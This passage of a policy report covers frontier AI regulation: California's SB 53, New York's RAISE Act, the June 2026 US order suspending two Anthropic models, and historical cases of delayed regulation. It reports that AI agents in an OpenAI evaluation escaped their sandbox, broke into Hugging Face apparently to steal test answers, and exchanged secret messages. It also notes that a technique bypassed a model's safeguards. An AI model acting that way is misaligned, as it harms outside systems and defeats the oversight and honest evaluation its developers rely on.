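This is close to the trajectory analysis that Newsom had requested, and it supports his critics. It shows that the forecast behind SB 1047 was reasonable, though it does not prove that the bill was a good one. Much of the evidence came from the companies' own reports, which they could have stopped publishing at any time. The experts took no position on any bill. They recommended public disclosure of safety information, outside evaluation, whistleblower protection and an incident reporting system, with thresholds that officials could revise.

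### SB 53 and the laws that followed

Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", who have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 operations. Most of its duties apply only to large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), these companies must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and must publish a report with each new frontier model.

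| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (in force since 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm it addresses | Mass casualties, or $500 million of damage | More than 50 deaths, or over $1 billion of damage |
| Release of a dangerous model | Prohibited if the risk is unreasonable | No prohibition |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Every year | None |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
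| Highest penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

The law lets companies decide what their frameworks contain. According to a California Assembly analysis from September 2025, the bill sets no particular standard and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. Legislators dropped a requirement for outside audits that was in an earlier version. Newsom said the bill "does a little, not enough", according to *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from ARI, an advocacy group that wants stronger rules. ARI objects that companies must keep their own commitments but the state has no systematic way to check that they do, so it has to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

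One duty covers models that the public has never seen. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. EU law largely does not apply to such models until a company intends to sell them. The word "any" weakens California's requirement, because a company can reduce what it has to report by doing less assessment.

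The compute threshold may already be a problem. According to the essay on perplexity by Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. If the company counts operations as the law does, those are not frontier models under SB 53. The text reproduced by CounselStack encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving such models. SB 1047 started from the same threshold, though its yearly revisions might have corrected it.

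New York followed with the RAISE Act, which Assemblyman Alex Bores introduced. The version its legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Before signing it that December, Governor Kathy Hochul obtained an agreement to bring it closer to SB 53, and New York dropped the restriction on release, as California had after Newsom rejected it. The final law is stricter than California's in some respects. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them, and repeat violations can cost $3 million. The law's duties begin in January 2027. Illinois has since passed a similar law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

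### Attempts to override the states

Many companies and federal politicians would prefer one national rule, or none, over separate laws in 50 states. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to block most state regulation of AI for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the provision, and an attempt to add a similar one to a defense bill failed later that year. In December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, and the country still had no comprehensive federal AI law in September 2026, according to Mission Local.

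The complaint about conflicting rules is reasonable in general, since a company cannot easily obey 50 definitions of a safe product. It is weaker here because California, New York and Illinois define a reportable incident in identical words. SB 53 also lets California accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule in place of its own.

When some states tried to respond forcefully to smoking, a weaker federal law overrode them, and Bommasani and colleagues count this among the reasons that smokers learned of the danger so late. A federal AI law could replace the state duties with equally good ones without any loss, but if it only cancelled them, it would remove a source of evidence while its supporters continued to say that evidence was lacking.

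### What the reports have revealed

The first serious test of SB 53 came within seven months. OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models, one unreleased, could carry out cyberattacks. For this evaluation, it had turned off some safeguards and confined the models to a computing environment without internet access. Agents running on the models found a previously unknown software flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to steal the evaluation's answers. Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents found a message board and left one another secret messages there, and that about 700 joined the attack.

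OpenAI may have had no legal duty to report any of this. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines the four kinds of incident that the state laws cover. Three require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth requires that a model deceive its developer to get around controls or monitoring, that it do so outside a test designed to elicit the deception, and that the deception show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Each condition was open to dispute. Officials would often need a detailed report to decide whether an incident met these conditions, but this definition entitles them to one only if it did.

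At a hearing on August 10, an official from the Office of Emergency Services confirmed that the incident "did not meet the threshold". Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems. None of these incidents triggered the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The public learned of them because Hugging Face and the developers chose to disclose them. OpenAI let two research groups investigate, but only for an 18-day period that began after it first noticed irregular activity. The groups agreed not to examine how well the company had responded.

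Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack, and the bill's text supports him well. Under the bill, an event counted as an incident if a model acted other than at a user's request, or if technical controls failed critically, as long as the event demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Nobody had to be injured, although OpenAI could still have disputed whether the attack demonstrably increased that risk. It is less certain that the bill would have prevented the attack. Its ban on unsafe use exempted reasonable evaluation, and the agents escaped during an evaluation. Its security and audit requirements would have applied, but nobody knows whether an auditor would have found the flaw.

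By late 2026, SB 53 had given the public little evidence beyond the companies' own frameworks and model reports. The state will not publish anonymised summaries of incidents until 2027, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), so outsiders cannot yet tell how many reports it has received. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying. A year is a short time in which to judge a new law, and officials may have learned things from the quarterly summaries that they have not made public. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend SB 53 as a first step towards resolving the evidence dilemma, but want the state to get fuller information about serious incidents and to strengthen outside evaluation.

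In August, OpenAI also called for a stronger law, asking California to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could bypass another company's security and expose its confidential information, as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. That wording fits the Hugging Face attack almost exactly, so it might miss other kinds of incident. Arnold and Llerena would instead require a report whenever an event is unexpected, shows advanced ability in a field such as biology or computer security, or reveals a failure of safeguards. They would let officials revise the list as they learn more, and allow slower and partly anonymous reporting to limit the burden. Their proposal is more likely to produce evidence before anyone is hurt. California's legislators, who questioned AI executives at another hearing in October,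 called for a "comprehensive" set of safeguards, according to Leathley's *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (2026).

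## The US order of June 2026 against two released AI models

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users from its two most capable models, which the company had released three days earlier. Anthropic withdrew both models for all users. The administration had spent the previous year and a half removing rules on AI developers, and it changed course only after AI's ability to find software flaws had become visible.

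### Few limits, then Mythos

President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order on AI on January 20, 2025, according to PPC Land (2026). In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced it would also repeal a Biden-era rule on exports of advanced chips and model weights, arguing that the rule "would have stifled American innovation". Two months later Trump signed *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (White House, 2025), an order to promote sales of complete American AI systems abroad. As late as March 2026, the administration's national AI framework ruled out a new federal agency for regulating AI, according to the Romanian news report *Guvernul SUA intensifică supravegherea inteligenței artificiale dezvoltate de companiile tech* (Jurnalul).

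The government tested some models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department that had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024. By June 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had also agreed to submit models before release, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. CAISI had carried out about 40 evaluations by May, some on unreleased models, but did not disclose which models it had tested. Companies took part voluntarily, and no rule determined what would happen if a model did something alarming.

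In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* treats this result as the main reason for the executive order that followed. Anthropic held the model back from general sale but gave about 50 organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could strengthen their defences first. In June it expanded the number to about 200. OpenAI announced its own specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. According to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026), the two companies' announcements effectively reshaped the administration's approach to AI.

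A software flaw is unusually persuasive evidence of a capability because the company that makes the software can reproduce it. Even officials who had dismissed forecasts about AI could accept this evidence without accepting a forecast. Other governments also reacted within weeks. According to the newsletter techieray, Japan convened a task force for its financial sector, South Korea set up a security committee, and the European Commission relied on the cybersecurity duties that EU law already placed on developers of general-purpose models.

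### The voluntary framework of June 2

The administration argued for months about how to respond. An early draft of the executive order would have made government vetting mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware, and a later one would have given officials access to new models for 90 days. Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that the White House invited technology executives to a signing in late May, then abruptly postponed it. Trump signed a nearly identical text on June 2.

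The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework. The National Security Agency would use classified tests of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks to decide whether it was a "covered frontier model". The developer of such a model could then give the government access for up to 30 days before even a limited release to other "trusted partners", which it would choose with officials. The order also called for a clearinghouse to coordinate the discovery and repair of software flaws, and for faster hiring of cybersecurity specialists.

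Another clause stated that nothing in the framework authorised mandatory licensing. This was partly a legal necessity, because Trump could not have created a licensing system without statutory authority, according to a commentary in Just Security. The White House also denied that it was overseeing AI models, saying in a social media post quoted by the law firm King & Spalding that such "government overreach" would chill free speech and innovation.

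Some observers thought the disclaimer mattered less than the tests. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that a workable mandatory system would need a government benchmark for dangerous abilities. OpenAI called on the same day for an immediate move to compulsory tests before the most powerful models are released. The Decoder points out that such tests would also favour large, well-funded companies such as OpenAI.

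### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, almost eight weeks before the framework's deadline. They share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Glasswing partners could use it, for defensive work. Fable 5 was on general sale, so Anthropic added stronger safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests likely to help an attacker. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company spent thousands of hours before the launch testing these safeguards with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private organisations.

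Researchers at Amazon then reported a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. According to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), the information reached officials through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a government letter barring every foreign national from both models, including people living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. The order took effect immediately. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it turned the models off for everyone.

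On June 26 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, allowed a list of trusted American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. His letter, which Reddie quotes, also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Fable 5 remained unavailable. The government restored access to the version with fewer safeguards first, which makes sense if it was relying on its knowledge of the users.

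That day OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, and said it had done so at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had planned an open launch and called the change bad news. The broad launch did not come until July, after the administration had given OpenAI what Axios, on July 8, called "the green light".

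The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on June 30, and customers regained access to Fable 5 the next day. The Indian Express (2026), citing a copy of Lutnick's letter that Reuters had seen, reports that as conditions Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, to tell the government about malicious activity, and to work with it on standards and releases for "Mythos, Fable, and future models". The last condition matters most because it also covers models that Anthropic had not yet built.

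Anthropic published a longer list of promises in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It would give government testers earlier access to models that substantially advanced abilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards on those models. It would also assign staff and computing power to joint research. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

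Much of this account comes from Anthropic, because the government never published its letter of June 12. The government has also not disclosed the legal basis for the order, its assessment of the weakness or how it chose the trusted organisations. According to Anthropic, the letter contained no specific details of the security concern.

### Why export controls fit badly

Like the European Union, the United States requires exporters to get a licence for listed dual-use items, including software and technical information. The Commerce Department issues these licences and can also privately notify a company that a particular transaction now needs one. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) says the June order was probably a letter of this kind, issued under a 2018 law. Commerce has often used such letters to stop sales of chip-making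 equipment to particular Chinese customers that might be involved in developing weapons of mass destruction. Just Security calls the June order's breadth unprecedented because it applied to every foreign national in the world.

The rules also cover "deemed exports". If an American engineer shows controlled blueprints to a foreign colleague in Ohio, the law can treat this as an export to the colleague's country, because the colleague could take the knowledge home. The same reasoning would require a licence before a French accountant living in Boston could ask Fable 5 to check a spreadsheet.

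The comparison with blueprints is weak because the accountant never receives the model. Its weights stay on a server while questions and answers travel over the internet. Reddie describes what crosses the border as access to a capability, not possession of the technology. It is still debatable whether existing law covers that access, and the government withdrew the order before any court had to decide.

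Nationality was also a poor indicator of who was dangerous. An American criminal could misuse Fable 5 as easily as a foreign one, and nearly all the foreigners who lost access were harmless. The order stopped American attackers only because Anthropic could not tell American users from foreign ones, so a company that checked passports could have kept serving those attackers.

Reddie sees the episode as part of a shift from regulating AI models to regulating their use. The June 26 letter partly fits that description because it depended on who would have access. But the June 12 order was a capability-based rule because it applied regardless of use, whether someone was working on an accountant's spreadsheet or attacking a bank.

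Export controls suit hosted models better because the developer can comply with them. Anthropic could turn off Fable 5 within hours. Reddie notes that open-weight models have so far avoided export restrictions, partly because nobody can contain them after publication. The US government therefore used its harshest control on the kind of model that is easiest to correct after release.

### Was the order justified?

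The best argument for the order is that export controls let the government act quickly, when Congress had passed no law on such models and the voluntary framework was not ready. The possible harm was also serious. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts, and Fable 5 has the same abilities behind its safeguards. If those safeguards had failed completely, attackers could have used the model against hospitals or power companies before anyone repaired the flaws it found. Finally, the decision was easy to reverse, as Collingridge recommended for decisions made in ignorance.

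Even critics accept part of this case. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law with a clear and fair process.

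The main objection concerns the evidence. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a margin of safety around the dangerous ones. A technique that gets past the classifiers may therefore unlock only requests within this margin, and Anthropic says that happened here. It found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same software flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tested could do that too. On these results, the reported weakness added almost no risk.

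Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, and its tests covered only what the Amazon researchers had found, though the same technique might unlock more. But the models it named were already available, so officials could have repeated the comparison. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong, and the government has published nothing that contradicts this. A suspension of a few days while officials checked would have been easy to defend, but eighteen days is much harder to justify on the public evidence. Officials may have had other information.

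Anthropic also argued that recalling a model over one narrow weakness would, if applied to every company, halt nearly all new releases, because no developer can make safeguards that nobody will ever get around. The government could answer that it was not applying this standard to everyone, but it announced no other standard, so other developers could not tell which weaknesses would lead to a recall. Some secrecy was reasonable, since publishing the technique would have helped attackers. But the government could have published a general standard without revealing the technique, such as how much a weakness must let people do beyond what other tools already allow.

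Altman accepted the need for extensive safety testing but disliked the government's power to choose customers. When Trump signed the June 2 order, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, had warned that such powers could be used against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic was already in court with the Defense Department over limits on military use of its models, so people suspected retaliation. The Center for American Progress also worries about elections, because the government could secretly approve early access for one party's organisation and refuse it to the other's. Nobody has shown that officials chose partners for political reasons in June, but without published criteria it would be difficult to find out.

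The order may also have had commercial effects abroad. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that such limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models. A bank in Frankfurt that lost access to Fable 5 overnight would have reason to consider a supplier whose service the US government could not cut off. Eighteen days is probably too short to have caused much of this damage, but customers may keep in mind that it could happen again.

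### Licensing in practice

By the end of June, people with quite different politics were saying that the United States was now, in effect, licensing AI models. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the June 2 order as the start of an involuntary approval system. Lee (2026) argued in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* that the delay to GPT-5.6 showed the government was adopting a policy for the whole industry rather than singling out Anthropic.

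Lutnick's language supports the claim. He wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). OpenAI had no legal duty to delay GPT-5.6, but it had just seen what could happen to a company whose release worried the government, so a request to delay carried more pressure than it would have before.

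Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9 without needing anyone's approval, so the practice of seeking approval began only afterwards, and two cases in one month do not prove that every later model needed permission. Anthropic and OpenAI also had to seek approval without much of the protection a licensing system usually provides, such as published criteria, a date by which to expect a decision and a right to appeal against a refusal. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* more cautiously describes the result as case-by-case intervention without clear rules, which is probably the most accurate description of June.

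### What earlier preparation could have changed

Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, blamed the confusion on officials who had dismissed the risks. He said, in remarks quoted by PYMNTS, that there had been "no preparatory work, no hiring of experts" and called the resulting system "almost vibes-based". This is somewhat unfair to CAISI, which had tested dozens of models and had access to Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. But the office was very small. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It also reports that the office's director lost the job within days of starting in April, the month of the first Mythos announcement, and that a successor resigned after a few months.

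The more important gap was that nobody had settled how serious a weakness found in testing must be to justify a recall, who would decide, or how a company could contest the decision. Officials could have settled these points in 2025, perhaps through a commitment that applied only once a model showed dangerous cyber abilities. Congress could also have passed a law letting the government suspend a hosted model directly, without having to treat a conversation with a chatbot as an export.

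Even if Trump had signed the same order in mid-April, its 60-day deadline would have fallen in mid-June, shortly after Anthropic released Fable 5. Waiting until this capability was visible left the government too little time to write even a voluntary procedure before the release.

The companies were late as well. Anthropic announced only after the order that it was working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for the severity of such weaknesses. The draft has four criteria: how much a weakness adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to discover. The scale would have given officials and companies common terms in June, although officials should be wary of using it to judge the companies that wrote it.

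Other problems would have arisen under any procedure. Safeguards will sometimes fail, and the ability that helps attackers find flaws also helps defenders repair them, so any restriction hinders both. When the government suspended Mythos 5, the defenders in Project Glasswing lost access to the newest model, though they could still use Anthropic's older ones. Officials and companies would still have disagreed about how much risk to accept, and Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department would have made any action against the company look suspicious. A court or a congressional committee could have used a published standard to judge the decision, though the standard would not have ended these arguments.

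### The framework in December 2026

The administration finished the voluntary framework by its August 1 deadline. An official confirmed this to reporters but gave no details of its contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House also would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

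Protect Democracy, a nonprofit organisation, sued for the documents. In September the government released 132 pages of records, but Marcus (2026) found in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed very little. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that in early November the White House's cyber office declined to produce key documents, despite its September agreement with the group. Meanwhile CAISI, since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had stopped publishing its research and still had no permanent leader. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been told to report informally to the White House.

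In late September Trump and six AI companies signed a separate, more public accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. In October a new federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, began work and told AI laboratories to report incidents. It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

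The task force met the companies again on December 3. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form internal teams and hire outside auditors by December 31 to monitor model safety. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum standards for internal controls, and each company aims to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance. Outsiders can check whether the companies meet these dates. But the accord covers how companies control their own models and does not settle when the government may stop a release.

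Only Congress can settle that in a lasting way. The Center for American Progress wants a law that lets the president restrict a model temporarily but requires disclosure and court review. Such a law would let the government act as quickly as it did in June, but much less arbitrarily. Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. Overriding a presidential veto would take 290 and 67 votes, so Wiblin expects narrower bipartisan measures, possibly including mandatory incident reports to Congress, to have a better chance than a broad AI law.

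## Why action waits: the cases compared

In most of the cases, governments wrote binding rules only after somebody had demonstrated the capability. The table below lists the first binding rule written for each capability, even if it covered only one country or only publicly funded work.

| Case | Predicted | Demonstrated | In use | First binding rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | 1933–1940 | July 1945 | August 1945 | 1946 in US law, 1970 by worldwide treaty |
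| Gene splicing | By 1971 | 1972–1973 | Research from 1973, medicines from 1982 | 1975–1976, for federally funded US laboratories |
| Bird flu that spreads between mammals | By 2004 | 2011 | Research only | 2013, for some US-funded projects |
| Blinding lasers | By 1973 | Prototypes by 1991 | None reported in war by 2015 | 1995 |
| Autonomous weapons | Before 2014 | Disputed | Some reports from recent wars | None |
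| Mirror bacteria | By 2012 | No | No | July 2026, for US federal funding |
| General-purpose AI (EU) | Decades earlier | 2020 | Widely since late 2022 | 2024, with duties from August 2025 |
| AI able to cause a catastrophe (California) | By 2024 | Partly, in 2025–2026 | No catastrophe, but a break-in in July 2026 | January 2026 |
| AI that finds software flaws on a large scale (US order) | By 2023 | April 2026 | By defenders since April 2026 | June 2026 |

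The rules also differed in what they covered and in how easily outsiders could check compliance.

| Case | What the rule attaches to | Can outsiders check compliance? | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | Materials and plants | Largely, but less well at big plutonium plants | Nine nuclear-armed countries |
| Gene splicing | Experiments | Partly, through grants | No documented harm to public health, and most limits gone by the early 1980s |
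| Bird flu | Experiments | Partly, through grants | Both papers published, then a US funding ban in 2026 |
| Blinding lasers | Weapons designed to blind | No inspections | US Army cancelled its rifle laser |
| Autonomous weapons | Nothing yet | With difficulty, because the difference may lie in software | Talks until 2028 |
| Mirror bacteria | Experiments | Partly, through grants | No known project to make one |
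| General-purpose AI (EU) | Uses, and models selected by compute | Partly, though much depends on what developers declare | Model duties in force, main duties on hiring and lending postponed |
| AI able to cause a catastrophe (California) | Developers, selected by compute and revenue | Very little, without audits | The 2026 break-in fell below the reporting threshold |
| AI that finds software flaws (US order) | Two models, by the user's nationality | Easily, because the developer hosted them | Lifted after 18 days |

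Some of these dates depend on definitions, especially for autonomous weapons. Mirror bacteria are the clearest case of a binding rule that came before any demonstration, though it covers only one government's funding. Most of the delay came while a capability was still a prediction, and once it was visible, action could follow quickly. Congress put bomb materials under government ownership a year after Hiroshima, and the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models two months after the first Mythos announcement.

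### Visible costs and unseen benefits

When the EU postponed its duties on hiring software, companies could estimate their savings, but a job applicant whom a better-tested tool would have shortlisted will probably never know it.

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal disaster spending with votes in US counties at the presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but on average did not respond to spending on preparation. Yet each dollar of preparation prevented an estimated $15 of damage, more than $7 of it within a single election cycle. Since much of the benefit came quickly, impatience cannot be the whole explanation. Another explanation is that people notice a relief payment but cannot see the damage that a flood barrier prevented.

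*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) disputes the common conclusion that voters do not want prevention. In its national surveys, large majorities of Americans favoured spending more on prevention, even if it meant less relief or higher taxes. Ballot measures on disaster prevention also passed as often as other measures. These results are compatible with findings that voters do not reward prevention spending, because people cannot reward spending they have never heard of. Gilens and colleagues also cite evidence that state legislators wrongly think their constituents care more about relief than prevention.

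An experiment in rural Malawi suggests another reason why action waits. In *Do Voters Prefer Relief Over Preparedness?*, Hartmann asked people to choose between hypothetical candidates. They valued effective preparation as much as effective relief, but they were more pessimistic about whether preparation would work.

If these studies are right, politicians may have more freedom to prepare for floods than they think. They may have less freedom with new technologies, because most people know what a flood does but few can picture what a law on AI laboratories would prevent.

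### Disasters, demonstrations and policy windows

The political scientist John Kingdon explained sudden policy changes in terms of three streams that usually run separately: the problems people worry about, the solutions experts have worked out, and the political mood. According to Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), a policy can get onto the agenda when the streams meet during a brief "policy window". In *After Disaster*, Birkland studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents as "focusing events", sudden disasters that make citizens and officials pay more attention to a problem.

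GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi* (2026) gives two examples from technology. The United States set up its first computer emergency response team only after the Morris worm spread across the early internet in 1988, because nobody had thought such an event plausible. By contrast, scientists had already discussed the danger of gene editing at length and broadly agreed that nobody should yet edit the genes of a future child, but no binding rule enforced this. A Chinese scientist announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018, and China made the practice a crime only afterwards. Better detection might have helped with the worm, but it would not have closed the legal gap in China.

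A demonstration can also create an opportunity for governments to act without a disaster. The Norinco sales leaflet helped create one for blinding lasers in 1995, and Claude Mythos Preview created one for AI in 2026. What governments did next depended on what they had already prepared. Sweden and Switzerland had raised the idea of a laser ban at a Red Cross conference in 1986, and the Red Cross had since held expert meetings, so governments could adopt a protocol within months. In June 2026, US officials had no procedure for suspending a dangerous model and used export controls, which were poorly suited to the task.

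Some people who worry about AI hope that a small disaster will bring good rules before a large one. Elmore (2025) calls this a fantasy in *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry*. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) examine how a crisis could lead to global coordination and recommend preparing for one. The June order supports their advice, because a worried government will use whatever powers it already has.

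### Underestimating fast growth

People often extend a curve as if it were a straight line. In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to continue an exponentially growing series of numbers, and most guessed far too low. Suppose a model's score on an open-ended test doubles every six months, rising from 1 to 2 to 4 in the first year. Someone who expects it to keep gaining 2 points every six months will predict a score of 12 by the end of the third year, but continued doubling gives 64.

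The California debate may be an example of people underestimating growth, since some dangers that members of Congress called hypothetical in 2024 looked much closer by the following spring. But the members had other reasons to oppose SB 1047, and nobody has shown that they misjudged how fast capabilities would grow. Gilens and colleagues doubt more generally that cognitive biases are strong and consistent enough to decide people's views on policy.

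People can also overestimate future capabilities, because rapid growth can slow down. The enthusiasts who expected brain implants to reach the speed of speech by 2020 had extrapolated too far from a period of rapid progress. An official needs recent measurements and some reason to think the trend will continue, such as planned spending on larger data centres.

### Demands for proof from people with a stake

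The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* attributes opposition to the precautionary principle partly to vested interests that expect short-term costs, and partly to scientists who want very strong evidence before they accept that something causes harm. Officials may have their own reasons to hold back. According to earlier research summarised in Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, once an agency admits a danger exists, the public expects it to act and may ask why it did not act sooner, while the affected industry may accuse it of causing hysteria.

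Industry can also influence which options lawmakers consider. *Regulating AI* (2026) examined reports by US state legislative committees and found that industry voices carried disproportionate weight. The committees hardly considered slowing or refusing the adoption of AI.

SB 1047 is the clearest case of this problem, because the companies that would have paid for the rules also held the best evidence on whether the rules were needed. But a financial stake does not always determine someone's position. OpenAI opposed that bill and two years later asked California for a stronger law, and Paul Berg postponed experiments of his own. People with a stake may also know the subject best, so dismissing their objections would be a mistake. It is fairer to ask them what evidence would change their minds and who could produce it. If they alone could produce it, they could come close to vetoing the rules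 by demanding proof.

### Vetoes, rivals and secrecy

Consensus rules give every government a veto. If each of the 128 members of the conventional weapons treaty had an independent 99% chance of accepting a text, the chance that all would accept it would be 0.99^128, or about 28%. Governments often follow their allies, so this only illustrates how small chances of refusal add up. Consensus also weakens the texts that do pass. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report on the November conference, says any deal is likely to reflect the lowest common denominator.

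But governments adopted the laser protocol under the same treaty in 1995. A veto causes delay only if a government wants to use it, and no major power wanted blinding lasers badly enough to block the protocol.

Rivalry is a common reason to want a veto. A government may accept that a technology is dangerous and still fear being the only one to give it up. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that this fear is less severe when states can tell each other's defensive preparations from offensive ones. States often cannot make that distinction with dual-use technology. In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union each wanted the other to take the riskier step first, and both refused.

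*GPS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for automated policy analysis, groups the nuclear arms race with an earlier naval race and the competition over AI. It argues that both sides sped up in each case because neither could verify the other's restraint. The researchers chose events that fit this mechanism, so their list cannot show how often rivals hold back. Even verifiable limits can lapse. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, provided for inspections but expired in February 2026. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center, this left the two countries without a binding arms control agreement for the first time in over 50 years.

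When developers keep a capability secret, outsiders go on treating it as a prediction after it already exists. The atomic bomb is the extreme case. AI companies are less secretive, but they see what a new model can do long before legislators do. After AI agents escaped their test environments in 2026, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, said companies' voluntary reports had proved insufficient. Arnold called for mandatory reporting, more visibility into how companies use models internally, and clear government powers to respond before the next major incident.

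Publishing everything would create a different danger, because rivals or criminals could use the information. Fermi's measurement of carbon, for example, would have been dangerous if Germany had read it. Confidential reporting avoids much of this problem because it gives inspectors the information without making it public.

### When waiting is reasonable

A government can be slow for bad reasons and still be right to wait. National Academies material on risk assessment describes a 1978 analysis by the economist Talbot Page, who weighed the cost of a false alarm against the cost of a missed danger. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, C the cost of acting when it is not, and L the extra loss from failing to act when it is. Acting has the lower expected cost when

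p × L > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (C + L).

If missing a real danger would do as much harm as acting on a false alarm, a government should act once the danger is more likely than not. If missing it would do 99 times as much harm, a probability above 1% is enough. Page therefore thought that a much lower standard of proof may suffice when the possible harm is many times greater than the benefit.

This kind of caution assumes, among other things, that protective measures take few resources from other work and that removing a suspected hazard creates no significant new risk. The National Academies also list these assumptions. Both are nearly true of a ban on making mirror bacteria, but neither is true of a ban on all advanced AI, which would delay medical research and better defences against cyberattacks.

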